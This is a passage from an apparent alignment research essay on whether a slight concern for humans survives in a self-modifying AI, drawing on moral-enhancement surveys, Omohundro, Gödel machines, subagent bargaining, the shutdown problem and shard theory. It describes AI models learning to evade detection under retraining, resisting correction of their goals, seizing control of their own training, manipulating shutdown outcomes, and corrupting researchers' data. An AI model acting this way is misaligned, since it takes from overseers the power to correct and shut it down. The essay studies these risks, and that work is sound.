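These studies mostly asked about having more of a trait, and someone might turn down extra kindness either because kindness is part of who they are and they don't want it tampered with, or because they don't think more of it would do them any good. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, 800 people were less interested in changing their honesty, compassion and fairness than their anxiety or sociability, even after the researchers allowed for how much of each trait they already had. *What's In It for Me?*, which reports four studies in Britain, traces this low priority to people's beliefs about how much well-being they would lose by becoming more moral. It finds no support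 for the explanation that moral traits seem harder to change.

That weakens the hope that reflection protects kindness. People who guard their kindness as part of who they are would refuse to have less of it as well as more, but people who find it a burden might accept less. None of these surveys asked whether people would delete a minor motive if they could, which is the most important question here.

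Some evidence points the other way. *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral* asked 1,818 people to name one change that would make them more moral, and the most common answer was greater compassion, but the question assumed that they wanted to improve. People may also object more to the method than to the result. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* describes an American study in which 293 people read about an empathy programme for a 13-year-old bully, delivered by either a pill or a video game. Participants disapproved of biomedical methods and were more open to other methods. An AI that routinely edited its parameters would have no particular reason to share that disapproval.

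### Is kindness anything like hunger?

Hunger returned after people stopped taking semaglutide because it is a strong drive with its own hormones and circuits. A weak value in a self-modifying AI may have no comparable mechanism to restore it.

Kindness probably has some bodily support. Byrnes argues that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives. If he is right, every child is born with at least the drives from which kindness can develop. But a lack of kindness doesn't seem to create a bodily deficit. No known hormone falls when a person has been selfish for a month and keeps him restless until he helps somebody. Loneliness may be the nearest equivalent, but it produces a wish for company, which a person can satisfy without doing anyone much good.

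Slight kindness towards distant strangers or other species probably has even less of this support. The woman's interest in herons must draw on some innate reward, perhaps pleasure in watching things move, but she learned the interest itself. No drug trial tests what she would do with a tool that could delete it.

### What could restore a value in an AI

A neural network has no counterpart to leptin. If an edit weakens a value, the parameters stay where the edit left them, and no deficit builds up to push them back. Someone or something outside the network would have to restore the value.

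Developers could retrain the system, but retraining is a weaker safeguard than hunger because developers can respond only to what they observe. Leptin tracks body fat itself, so a dieter cannot raise it by acting well fed. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in 2026, recounts a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in which developers penalise an AI called Alex whenever they catch it misbehaving. Each round of training makes Alex better at avoiding detection, until the developers see no misbehaviour. Retraining might likewise restore kind behaviour without restoring the kindness behind it. Further training can also erode values by accident.

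A saved copy of an earlier version of the system preserves a weak value exactly, which the human body doesn't do for any motive. But the copy has no effect until someone loads it, and loading it discards what the system has learned since. Someone must first notice that the value is gone and want it back enough to accept that loss.

Both safeguards end if the developers lose interest, go out of business, or lose control of the AI's training and storage to the AI itself. An AI able to rewrite itself thoroughly would be well placed to take that control. Someone on semaglutide has to keep injecting it because the body keeps working to restore hunger, whereas an AI might need to disable its restoring process only once.

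The AI might choose not to. Like the patient who missed his desire, it could have other values that give it a reason to keep the weak one, so it might leave the retraining in place or guard the old copies. The weak value would then depend on the rest of the coalition for the support that hunger gets from the body.

### Drives that cost little to satisfy

A value needs less protection if nothing in the mind gains by removing it. Redwood Research makes a related point about hunger. Almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if that were the only way to eat, but where food is cheap, hunger is compatible with being a good person. Once people have eaten, the drive has little influence on what they do, and nobody proposes removing it.

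The post applies this to preferences that developers did not intend an AI to have, such as a wish for high scores. It recommends granting those that are easy to satisfy, as long as the AI isn't caught acting dangerously and the policy doesn't make it much less useful or more ambitious. In one example, an AI wants the developers to compute a training update with a reward of 1, and doesn't care whether they ever use the update. If it were sure of getting this, it would refuse any plan with more than a 1% chance of ending in a reward of 0. The developers can easily compute such an update after every task.

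Redwood's argument is about conflict between an AI and its developers, but it also applies to conflict among the values of a single mind. A motive that takes little to satisfy rarely interferes with the others, so removing it would do little to further them. The woman's feeder uses a bag of seed every few weeks. An AI's slight concern for humans might be just as easy to satisfy if it only required leaving them one planet out of many.

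Satisfying a strong drive also changes the balance among the motives that remain. A well-fed person has more attention for birds. But the change can be harmful. Redwood describes an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious and misaligned, and warns that satisfying the first group would leave the ambitious ones more or less in control of its behavior, although the AI would still be unusually afraid of getting caught. Redwood also worries that training a satisfied AI to work harder might make it care less about what used to satisfy it, much as people get used to a higher salary.

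Hunger is also harder to lose than an easily satisfied value in an AI. A person who has just eaten still can't get rid of the drive to eat, whether or not he sees any point in keeping it. An AI that could delete a value with a single edit would need some reason to keep it, and being easy to satisfy doesn't provide one. The AI might delete the value just to make its goals simpler.

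## An agent that can rewrite its own goals: when a small term is worth keeping

An AI considering whether to delete a value to simplify its goals could judge the change only by the goals it already had, including the one it might delete. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this point to argue that capable agents will protect their goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines a malicious arsonist persuading an agent that loves books to burn them instead. Its future self would then destroy what it now cares about, so the change is terrible by its present goals.

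The argument usually concerns an agent's main goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot that resists anyone who tries to make it care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The same reasoning applies to a minor goal the agent already has. A robot that cared mostly about chess and very slightly about checkers would have a reason to keep its interest in checkers, because without it the robot would play less checkers. That loss would matter very little to the robot, so it might still delete the interest for a small benefit.

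### Judging new goals by old ones

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) builds this idea into a design that runs ordinary problem-solving software alongside a program that searches for proofs. The Gödel machine rewrites itself when the search program proves that a particular rewrite would bring higher utility than leaving the software alone and continuing to search. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, its utility, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Here, utility also accounts for the computing resources used, including those used by the search. The machine can rewrite any of its software, even the search program and the utility function, but it can adopt a new utility function only after proving that the change would bring higher utility under the old one.

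Schmidhuber also offers a looser rule, under which the machine makes any change it can prove will not make things worse. Suppose the machine has a slight preference about something it can prove it will never affect. The strict rule lets it delete the preference only if doing so brings some benefit, such as freed memory, while the looser rule lets it delete the preference without any benefit.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) dropped the requirement of proof and studied agents that can make any edit at any time. At each step, the agent chooses both what to do in the world and which utility function to use at the next step. To keep its goals, it selects the same function again. The function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores, multiplying by a discount factor γ for each step of delay.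 The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99.

Everitt and colleagues' main example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward that depends on whether it wins. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility to 1 whatever happens. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future, and they compare three ways it could do so.

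A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. It types the command because every later step will then score 1. Theorem 14 proves that no other plan can do better by this standard. Afterwards the agent has no reason to win at chess, and it might care only about surviving to keep receiving its scores.

An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function but assumes that it will keep choosing actions as it does now, even if it modifies itself. According to Theorem 15, it therefore expects the same value whether or not it makes an edit. It may or may not edit itself, and it could ruin itself by accident.

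A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how its edited self would behave. A self with a guaranteed score of 1 would win fewer games, so the agent doesn't use the command. By Theorem 16, if the agent starts with the best policy (rule for choosing actions) by this standard, every policy it later adopts will do as well as the first by its original utility function, in every situation it reaches.

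Even if Theorem 16 holds, a realistic agent might hack the chess program to report wins, since that changes the information its utility function receives without changing the function. It would also resist its designers if they tried to correct a mistake in its goals.

None of these theorems depends on the size of a value. The hedonistic agent throws away its strongest goals along with its weakest, and the ignorant agent could lose either. Under the theorem for the realistic agent, the agent's behavior is preserved, but its utility function can change in ways that don't affect its choices. The agent could therefore lose a weak value that could never affect a choice. But if the value might change even one choice in a situation the agent considers possible, deleting it slightly lowers the agent's expected utility.

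### The price of deleting a small term

Suppose the agent's utility function is

U = (1 − e)A + eB,

where A scores how well the world satisfies its strong value, B does the same for its weak value, and e is one millionth. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Deleting B raises expected U only if (1 − e) times the gain in A is greater than e times the loss in B, so the condition is

gain in A > [e / (1 − e)] × loss in B.

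If e is one millionth, the fraction in brackets is 0.000001000001. Even if deletion lowered B from 1 to 0, a rise in A from 0.5 to 0.500002 would more than make up for it.

To meet the condition, the extra A must come from something that only deleting B makes possible. After the deletion, the agent would use B's former resources for A, so A would rise. That rise doesn't count, because the agent could have moved those resources without editing itself, and would already have done so if that increased U.

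A realistic agent therefore won't delete a value just because it is small. But it would lose little by deleting it, so many ordinary benefits could outweigh that loss.

### Keeping a value without funding it

An agent can keep a value and still give it nothing. This happened with the woman who spent all 55 hours on work when each hour was worth as much as the one before. It also happens when B has a weight of one millionth, if the agent has 50 million computers to divide between A and B and each score now grows with the number of computers instead of stopping at 1. The agent gives all the computers to A.

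If each computer adds one point to whichever value it serves, moving a computer from A to B subtracts 0.999999 from U and adds 0.000001, so the agent does best by giving all 50 million computers to A.

If the scores are logarithms of the number of computers, Omohundro's "resource balance principle" applies, so the agent should move resources until an extra unit would add the same utility wherever it went. If A has a computers and B has b, an extra computer is worth 0.999999/a to the agent when it goes to A and 0.000001/b when it goes to B. These are equal when A has 49,999,950 and B has 50, so B's share is exactly e.

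These two cases also differ in what the agent loses by deleting the small term. In the first, B was getting no computers, so deleting it doesn't change how the computers are used. B could still break ties between options that are equally good by A's standard, for example if the agent had to choose between two such sites for a data centre and herons nested on one of them. The agent loses less by deleting B when such ties are rarer.

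In the second case, deleting B would leave it with no computers, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no finite gain in A could justify that. This is a quirk of the formula. Suppose instead that one of B's 50 computers will keep serving it whatever the agent does. Deleting B then frees 49 computers for A and cuts B's score by 3.91, for a net fall in U of about 0.0000029. About 147 more computers for A would make up the difference, so the agent would delete B if doing so brought in another 150, only three times the number B was using.

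### What could cover the price

The most direct benefit of deleting a term is that it saves computing resources. Omohundro says an agent might delete parts of its utility function that it doesn't expect to use if storing them takes a lot of space, though he thinks this is unlikely. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give the example of an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the agent has settled the conjecture, its only reason to delete the irrelevant half of its utility function is to save memory.

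A value that the agent still acts on can take computing as well as memory, because the agent must work out what the value requires. If A rises in proportion to the computing available, and the agent spends more than about a millionth of its computing on B, deleting B could be worthwhile. Human welfare is hard to define and harder to measure, so even a slight concern for it might well use that much. But the agent could keep B and estimate it more crudely, which might save nearly as much computing while sacrificing less of B. That would favour reinterpreting B over removing it, and a crude estimate of what is good for humans could drift far from what humans would choose.

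A vague or complicated term may also make it harder for an agent that requires proofs to prove that a rewrite is useful, so removing the term could allow many improvements. Schmidhuber notes that the machine only has to show which option is better, not calculate the exact utility of a change. This counts against a small term, because if B can never contribute more than a millionth, the machine only has to prove that A gains more than that and never has to work out what B requires.

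Other agents might also offer an agent something in return for changing its goals. According to Omohundro, a very poor system might accept payment to adopt a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system might accept changes that left it with some of its original goals. Miller and colleagues set out three conditions that cover most such cases: the agent expects the change to leave it better off by its old utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and others can see at least part of its utility function.

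In one example game, an AI promises to reward Alice if she plays Nice. Once she has done so, the AI has no reason to keep its promise. Alice foresees this and plays Mean. If the AI could visibly give itself a strong dislike of breaking such promises, she would play Nice, and the AI would do better even by its old goals.

Deals of this kind could strengthen a concern for humans. In the story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, an AI that cares only about paperclips gives equal weight to its programmers' wishes so that they won't turn it off. When it becomes powerful enough to ignore them, it no longer wants to. But an AI that was already far stronger than everyone else would have little reason to make such a deal, and a rival could just as well offer an AI a deal to drop its concern for humans. Miller and colleagues expect competition among many evenly matched AIs to push each one to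 replace nearly all its original goals with goals that win favour with the others.

Deleting a value could also satisfy another value directly. Omohundro gives the odd example of an agent that wants its stored utility function to equal zero, so it must change the function to get what it wants. A more familiar case is a judge who wants to get rid of a racist bias. If A included a preference against caring about B, deleting B would itself raise A, and the agent would probably delete B if it were small.

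### When the assumptions fail

All of this assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to do so. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal when it stops pursuing it.

In one version of an example from *A Timing Problem*, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied that she makes her mistake earlier, when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and needs to press the button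 to achieve it.

The critic seems right about any agent that wants the wall to end up blue, whatever it wants later. But an agent could have goals that matter to it only while it has them, and by those goals it would lose nothing by removing a weak value. Greater intelligence alone would not make that agent realistic, because it would also have to care now about what happens after its goals change.

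Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed this by considering an agent whose initial plan falls short of the best one by at most a small amount ε. By step t, self-modification could cost such an agent as much as

ε / γ^(t − 1)

of the utility it could still have gained from then on, until it had lost everything. The loss can grow this fast because the agent discounts the future, so a disaster far enough ahead looks like a small error now.

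Suppose γ is 0.99, so the highest possible total is 100. B can contribute at most a millionth of that, or 0.0001. If ε is also 0.0001, the agent could delete B at the first step and stay within its margin of error. In the worst case, it could instead make edits that stayed within that margin but left it useless even for A after about 1,375 steps. Tětek and colleagues claim only that the agent's small initial error doesn't rule this out, not that every such agent would deteriorate this badly.

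Other imperfections are less dangerous. If an agent chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or too low a discount factor, self-modification does not increase the most it can lose. But this does little to protect a weak value such as B, because a utility function accurate to within one millionth might leave it out.

The result about beliefs also covers only beliefs about what the agent will observe in the world. Both papers assume that the agent knows exactly which new policy or utility function it is choosing, which might not be true of an AI that edited its own neural network.

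A value coalition most clearly violates the assumption that one utility function is used to evaluate everything. Suppose the part of the mind that approves edits scores them by A alone, although B still influences everyday choices. Deleting B then counts as no loss, so saving a single computer would be reason enough to do it. Even if the editing part foresaw every effect on A and made no mistakes by its own standard, it could still delete B.

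Separate judging can also help a weak value, as it did in the person who gave up sneering because of a faint doubt. If B belonged to a subagent that could veto edits, B's tiny weight would matter much less.

### Fear of one's successors

An agent that can't be sure its edits will preserve its goals might decide not to make them. This is why Salib, a law professor, doubts that AIs will want to improve themselves. In a 2024 article, which LawAI reposted in 2026 with the argument unchanged, he says that if humans should fear more capable AIs with different goals, an AI should fear them too, including any it creates by improving itself.

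An AI might try to avoid the problem by training its successor on the same objective its developers used. Salib argues that this would not be enough, because an AI can learn goals that were only correlated with reward in training. In one experiment, an AI learned to collect keys and open chests in an environment with more chests than keys. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

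An AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal, while a successor it trained on the same objective might come to value casting it. The first AI would consider the successor a failure, no matter how many paperclips the successor made. The first AI also couldn't easily copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal would be spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

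For an AI, changing itself would be no safer than building a separate successor. Salib points out in a forum reply that if the changed AI had different goals, it would want to keep them rather than change back.

Salib expects AIs to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can reliably pass on their goals. If so, an AI at roughly the human level would choose not to improve itself until it had solved the problem of passing on its goals. He predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly that level if the decision were left to the AIs. He adds that AIs might be better than humans at agreeing to hold back, since they might be able to show one another their code.

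The most serious objection is that many improvements put no goals at risk. An AI could run the same network on faster chips or more efficient software without changing its parameters. Schmidhuber observes that it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the trouble, whatever its exact utility. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but he replies that humans might notice an AI building a chip factory, and that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. The first reply doesn't apply to faster software, and the second is speculative. His argument is much stronger against retraining, which changes the parameters that hold the AI's goals.

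An AI's reluctance also matters less if someone else controls the edits. Salib concedes that humans may push AI past human level themselves, though he suggests that AIs might try to prevent this by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code.

Even if Salib is right, this caution would protect a weak value mostly by accident. Suppose an upgrade had a one-in-ten chance of wiping out B but posed no danger to A. Under the agent's utility function, the expected loss would be one ten-millionth, and almost any improvement in A would outweigh it. The agent's caution would protect B only if the same mistake might also damage A. An AI that learned how to pass on its strong goals, but not its weak ones, would have almost no reason to keep delaying upgrades.

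## Two subagents that can sign a contract: what happens to the weaker one

A veto could protect even a value with a weight of one millionth, because a subagent with a veto can block any change it regards as worse, however little it influences everyday choices. But vetoes also block some changes that would leave every subagent better off, so the subagents have a reason to trade their vetoes away. If they do, the weaker subagent's protection depends on the terms of the trade.

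### Two vetoes and a pizza

The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that a coalition whose members hold vetoes has a reason to turn itself into a single utility maximiser. Pizza toppings make the reasoning easy to follow. Suppose that a mind consists of two subagents. One hates anchovies, the other loves them, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. With invented numbers, their utilities might be:

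| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovy hater | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Anchovy lover | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A pizza arrives every evening, mushroom on three evenings out of four and anchovy on the fourth. The mind can make one swap, either mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. It can't swap mushroom directly for pepperoni.

The hater vetoes the first swap, which would take it from 1 to 0, and the lover vetoes the second, which would take it from 2 to 1. So the mind eats whatever arrives. Over many evenings the hater averages 0.75 and the lover 0.5.

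Now suppose they can sign a contract that gives up both vetoes. If they made every possible swap, they would eat anchovy on three evenings out of four. The hater's average would fall to 0.5, so the hater wouldn't sign. They do better by swapping every anchovy pizza for pepperoni, but only one mushroom pizza in three, chosen at random, for anchovy. They still eat anchovy on one evening in four, and pepperoni replaces mushroom on another. The hater now averages 1.0 and the lover 0.75.

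A mind that could modify itself could write this contract into its decision rule. It would then act as if it doubled the hater's score, added the lover's and maximised the total. Swapping anchovy for pepperoni raises the total from 2 to 5. Swapping mushroom for anchovy leaves it at 2, so the mind can decide at random whether to make that swap. More generally, if the subagents can randomise, any contract they could not both improve on maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

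Both values remain, but the contract has replaced the subagents' vetoes with weights, and both subagents have gained. The gains could still have gone mostly to one side. If the mind swaps every anchovy pizza, it can swap anywhere from one in six to two in three of the mushroom pizzas without making either subagent worse off. The hater takes the whole gain at one in six, and the lover takes it at two in three. After the merger, the subagent that gained less can no longer veto anything and has only its weight.

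The argument came out of work on shutdown buttons. Wentworth (2023), in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, considers an AI that should do useful work but never use resources to influence whether someone presses its button. A1 and A2 are two outcomes with the button unpressed, of which A2 is better, and B1 is an outcome with the button pressed. The AI should give up resources to get from A1 to A2, but not to move between either of them and B1. It can't consider B1 exactly as good as both, because A1 and A2 would then be equally good. Its preferences must therefore be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor considers them equal. Together, the pizza subagents also have incomplete preferences, with mushroom as A1, pepperoni as A2 and anchovy as B1.

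Such an AI could commit in advance to causing a press in some cases that would have ended in A1. It could also commit to preventing a press in an equal number of cases that would have ended in B1, so that those end in A2 instead. The overall chance of a press stays the same, but the AI gets more of what it prefers and now decides which cases end in shutdown. Wentworth concludes that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. He allows that it is easy to design a not very clever agent whose incomplete preferences are stable, but hard to do so without severely limiting the agent's abilities or the variety of situations it meets.

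### Does a competent mind have to merge?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wants to build AIs with incomplete preferences, replied that Wentworth and Lorell's result depends on a short-sighted veto rule. Each pizza subagent judges the current swap and ignores what could follow. A mind with the same preferences could use other decision rules.

A mind of this kind is vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose it has a pepperoni pizza and someone offers to swap it for anchovy. It has no preference between the two, so it might accept. If someone then offers mushroom for the anchovy, it might accept again and end up with a pizza that both subagents like less than the pepperoni. A mind that foresaw this might complete its preferences to prevent it.

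Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead recommends resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because they think an agent's preference between two options shouldn't depend on what happened earlier. Thornley replies that an AI designer only needs resolute choice to be possible, and that people make plans and stick to them all the time.

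Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) sets out a detailed rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent considers the plans that are currently acceptable to it and follows any that was not strictly worse than another plan at an earlier point. A mind that had traded pepperoni for anchovy could keep the anchovy, but it could not then trade the anchovy for mushroom, because it could have kept the pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about the future.

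Such an agent could also get the gains in the pizza example while keeping its two utilities separate. It compares whole plans, and the randomised plan scores higher on both utilities than eating whatever arrives. As long as randomising is an option, the agent will do what the contract requires.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that the agent's two standards do not slowly become one if the agent knows what choices lie ahead. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and anyone watching can then predict that it will end up there. But the mule still doesn't prefer hay, and it might go to the water tomorrow.

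Unexpected new options can force the agent to settle some comparisons, but Petersen proves a limit on how many. The result covers options that fall into groups, where the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none from different groups. If the agent always avoids options worse than one it knew it could have had, its choice stays open among at least as many options as there are groups. For example, mushroom and pepperoni make one group and anchovy another, so the choice between pepperoni and anchovy stays open however many pizzas the agent has eaten. The proof leaves out chance events, though Petersen suspects that including them would change little.

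Wentworth objected that this rule protects the wrong thing. As he understood it, the agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete, so the completion happens all at once instead of gradually. An AI that had picked a plan in which someone presses its shutdown button might then make sure the button gets pressed, which nobody wanted. Petersen agreed that the rule alone doesn't make an AI safe to shut down and left that to the other parts of Thornley's proposal. But he denied that picking a plan completes the agent's preferences, since the agent could choose differently if offered the same options again.

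Thornley and Wentworth disagree partly because they define a lack of preference differently. Thornley says an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random, while Wentworth says it lacks one if it would not trade either for the other. If such an agent gets an anchovy pizza by luck, it would not swap it for the other option under Wentworth's definition, but it might under Thornley's.

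Thornley concedes that resolute agents behave in money pumps as if they had completed their preferences. He thinks this is harmless for shutdown, because completion can only fill gaps in an agent's preferences, not reverse existing ones, and his agents would already prefer not to resist. Wentworth eventually wrote that he too was reasonably optimistic about solving the problem, but was still unsure whether Petersen had solved it.

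These replies defeat the claim that a competent mind must become a single utility maximiser to avoid exploitation, but they are less relevant to a mind whose parts really do negotiate. Petersen distinguished a single agent with incomplete preferences from a group of subagents, and he regarded collusion among the subagents as the main obstacle to building the first out of the second. The parts of a value coalition like those shard theory describes may well collude. By Wentworth and Lorell's reasoning, they then have a motive to sign a contract, whether or not it takes the form of a utility function.

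### Dogs and diamonds

One defender of shard theory reached a similar conclusion in an online discussion, with a condition that Wentworth's version lacks. In the example, an agent cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog-shard sometimes makes it daydream at work about dogs, so it earns less and, over its life, ends up with fewer dogs as well as fewer diamonds. Both shards would do better if the daydreaming stopped. Given enough time and the ability to self-modify, they would settle on a way of making decisions in which neither obstructs the other.

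The condition is that the shards judge any proposed utility function by their existing standards. A badly chosen function might be best satisfied by filling half the universe with tiny objects that technically count as dogs and the other half with objects that technically count as diamonds. The dog-shard would foresee this and reject the function. On this view, a utility function is a rule of thumb that the shards adopt for their own purposes, and they would care most about how it performs in the situations they expect to meet.

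The condition matters for a weak value because a merger can keep that value in the utility function but leave it no influence on what the agent does. The woman who gave all 55 hours to work still had birds in her utility function. If a subagent representing her interest in birds had been a party to the contract and had understood the arithmetic, it should have refused a formula that always counts an hour of work for more than an hour with birds.

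Shard theorists have described moral philosophy as the same kind of negotiation. When someone attracted to utilitarianism finds a case where it conflicts with their existing values, they may revise the new principle, restrict it to other cases or give it up. The older values accept the new one only if it doesn't conflict with them too badly, which gives an existing value some protection even when it is weak.

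A participant in the dogs-and-diamonds discussion asked why the final arrangement wouldn't be an explicit utility maximiser whose function represents both values. That would prevent the values from obstructing each other even in situations nobody had foreseen, and would make it easier for the agent to merge with others. The defender had already accepted that many shard-based minds would end up as something like this. The participant then raised three worries. The shards might pick a bad function by mistake, since a single shard may not be clever. They might pick one that suited the AI but not humans, if the human-like values among them had less relative power than they have in people. And competition might push AIs to become more like optimisers before they were ready.

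The first worry is the most serious for a weak value. The dog-shard is supposed to reject outcomes it foresees as bad, but a shard that activates only when a dog is nearby may be inactive when the agent compares formulas for the far future, and its approval would then have no effect on the choice.

Soares raises a related objection to the training plan in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), by Alex Turner, the co-founder of shard theory. In the plan, an AI trains on mazes, games and other tasks, each ending with a diamond and a reward, until it has a diamond-shard. Turner did not aim for an AI that cared only about diamonds, which he thought would be extremely hard to produce. Soares replied that training an AI to think well would also give it values about thinking, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently, and that nothing in the plan showed that its value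 for diamonds would prevail over these once it began to reflect.

For Soares, the outcome depends heavily on how the agent resolves its inconsistencies. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one after another, yet some could drop a nuclear bomb. A person who noticed this might decide to care about distant strangers as much as about someone in front of them, or to care about the person in front of them as little as about strangers. Both answers are consistent, and the strength of the original feelings doesn't determine which one the person reaches. A weaker feeling can even win, as when a quiet doubt overcomes a strong enjoyment of sneering.

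Turner appealed to goal preservation, answering that an agent that decides mainly by what leads to more diamonds will refuse to stop caring about them. Turner agreed that the process looks sensitive in some ways and needs much more serious work, such as "a mathematical theory of value coalitions".

He also distinguished two kinds of conflict. A shard that wants staples and a shard that wants diamonds compete for energy and materials, but neither objects to what the other wants. They can trade, perhaps with each taking the comets best suited to its goal. Hostility to an outgroup, however, directly opposes kindness, altruism and empathy, and those shards may work together to remove it. A slight concern for humans would probably be more like the wish for staples, since it would take some resources from the rest of the coalition without opposing any of its other values. I don't think this guarantees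 that the concern would survive, but it is a reason for hope.

 

Turner's defence also relied on the diamond-shard being strong when reflection began, and a weak shard would not have that advantage. Another participant expected the final values to reflect mainly the few shards most closely tied to the agent's reasoning, such as an interest in science or a drive for power. Seeing ice cream may trigger an urge to eat it, but only a belief that eating it is morally valuable is likely to shape what a person wants to become. Safety-related values in an AI might resemble the urge, so that the planning part of the mind treats them as quirks to work around. Someone else suggested training the AI on reflection too, by rewarding it when it reflects and concludes in favour of diamonds. That would leave open how far values learned in mazes carry over to reflection.

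### When one party can delete the other

In all these negotiations, each subagent has something to bargain with. The one that loves anchovies could refuse to sign, and the mind would go on eating whatever arrived. What each party gets if they reach no agreement is called the disagreement point, and the power to delete a subagent changes it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strong subagent and a weak one must divide one unit of resources, and that each values its share in proportion to the share's size. Neither can delete the other. If they fail to agree, they obstruct each other, so the strong one gets 0.7, the weak one gets 0.1, and they waste the remaining 0.2.

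The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers will settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If s is the strong subagent's share and w the weak one's, they maximise

(s − 0.7) × (w − 0.1), where s + w = 1.

The product is largest when both gain the same amount, so each gets half of the 0.2 they would have wasted. The strong subagent ends up with 0.8 and the weak one with 0.2.

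Now suppose the strong subagent can delete the weak one, losing 0.001 in the process. If the talks fail, it will do so, leaving itself with 0.999 and the weak subagent with nothing. The two therefore bargain only over the 0.001 that deletion would waste. Each gets half, so the weak subagent's share falls from 0.2 to 0.0005, even though it wants the same things as before and the strong subagent hasn't deleted it.

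| Cost of deletion | Strong subagent's share | Weak subagent's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| more than 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Above 0.3, deletion would leave the strong subagent with less than the 0.7 it gets from a stalemate, so the threat of deletion is not credible and the outcome is the same as in the first bargain.

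Human internal bargaining resembles the case in the bottom row. The Friday drinker's sober self cannot delete the wish to drink, so it has to keep dealing with it. Minor motives in people survive under bargains of that kind, so their survival is weak evidence of what they would get if a stronger motive could easily remove them.

A share of 0.0005 might still be enough for a value that is easy to satisfy. If an AI controlled a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that share would be 50 million stars. But the strong subagent also gains only 0.0005 by making a deal instead of deleting its rival. If it would lose more than that by negotiating and keeping the deal, deletion would be the better choice.

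The order of events matters too. Suppose the subagents agree on 0.8 and 0.2 before either can delete the other, and then merge into an agent that maximises

0.8 × log(strong value's resources) + 0.2 × log(weak value's resources).

The merged agent will keep the same division of weights, and when it later gains the power to edit itself, it will count deleting the weak value as a loss. If the power to delete comes before the merger, the weights are more likely to be 0.9995 and 0.0005. A weak subagent should therefore want to merge early, while it still has a veto to trade.

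### What makes deletion expensive

Deleting the weak value may also damage the strong one, because the same parameters in a neural network can contribute to several values. If deletion destroyed a tenth of what the strong value could achieve, the weak value would get 0.05 in the illustration, a hundred times what it gets when the strong value loses only 0.001. This protection would shrink as the AI learned to edit itself more precisely.

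Subagents that can inspect one another might also be harder to delete. The weak one could notice preparations for its removal and obstruct them before they were complete, and each could check that the other had bound itself to the contract. But inspection would also show the strong subagent what to cut. Inspection helps the weak subagent only if that subagent can still do some damage when it notices the threat.

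A third possibility is that no value controls the edits directly. Some writers who build on shard theory think that people have a planner, a general problem-solving mechanism that searches for plans to satisfy the weighted sum of all their shards' preferences. In such a mind, a strong shard could delete a weak one only through a plan that the planner accepted, and the weak shard's preferences would count in that decision. A shard can oppose such a plan because it foresees less of what it values. Some shards can also recognise themselves in the mind's model of the world and oppose their own removal directly.

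However, the planner's judgment affects what it preserves. Many shards are only reactions to particular situations, so the planner has to work out what goals they imply, and often more than one answer is defensible. A weak value could therefore survive with a different meaning. A shard that the others overrule too often may also fade without any decision to remove it.

On the same account, the planner may create or destroy shards for the good of the whole. People do this when they build a useful habit or go to therapy to lose a fear of spiders. The planner can also misjudge what the whole needs, since a bad argument that sounds logical can persuade it. If an AI's planner came to see a slight concern for humans the way people see a fear of spiders, it could remove that concern on behalf of everything else the AI valued.

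## A coalition that lasts for centuries: how time changes the odds for a weak value

People rarely decide which of their values to keep, but an AI might review its values every hour, and at any review it could drop a slight concern for humans. A long future might therefore only give a weak value more chances to disappear, whereas it strengthened the Friday drinker's rule because more Fridays depended on it.

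### Risk per review

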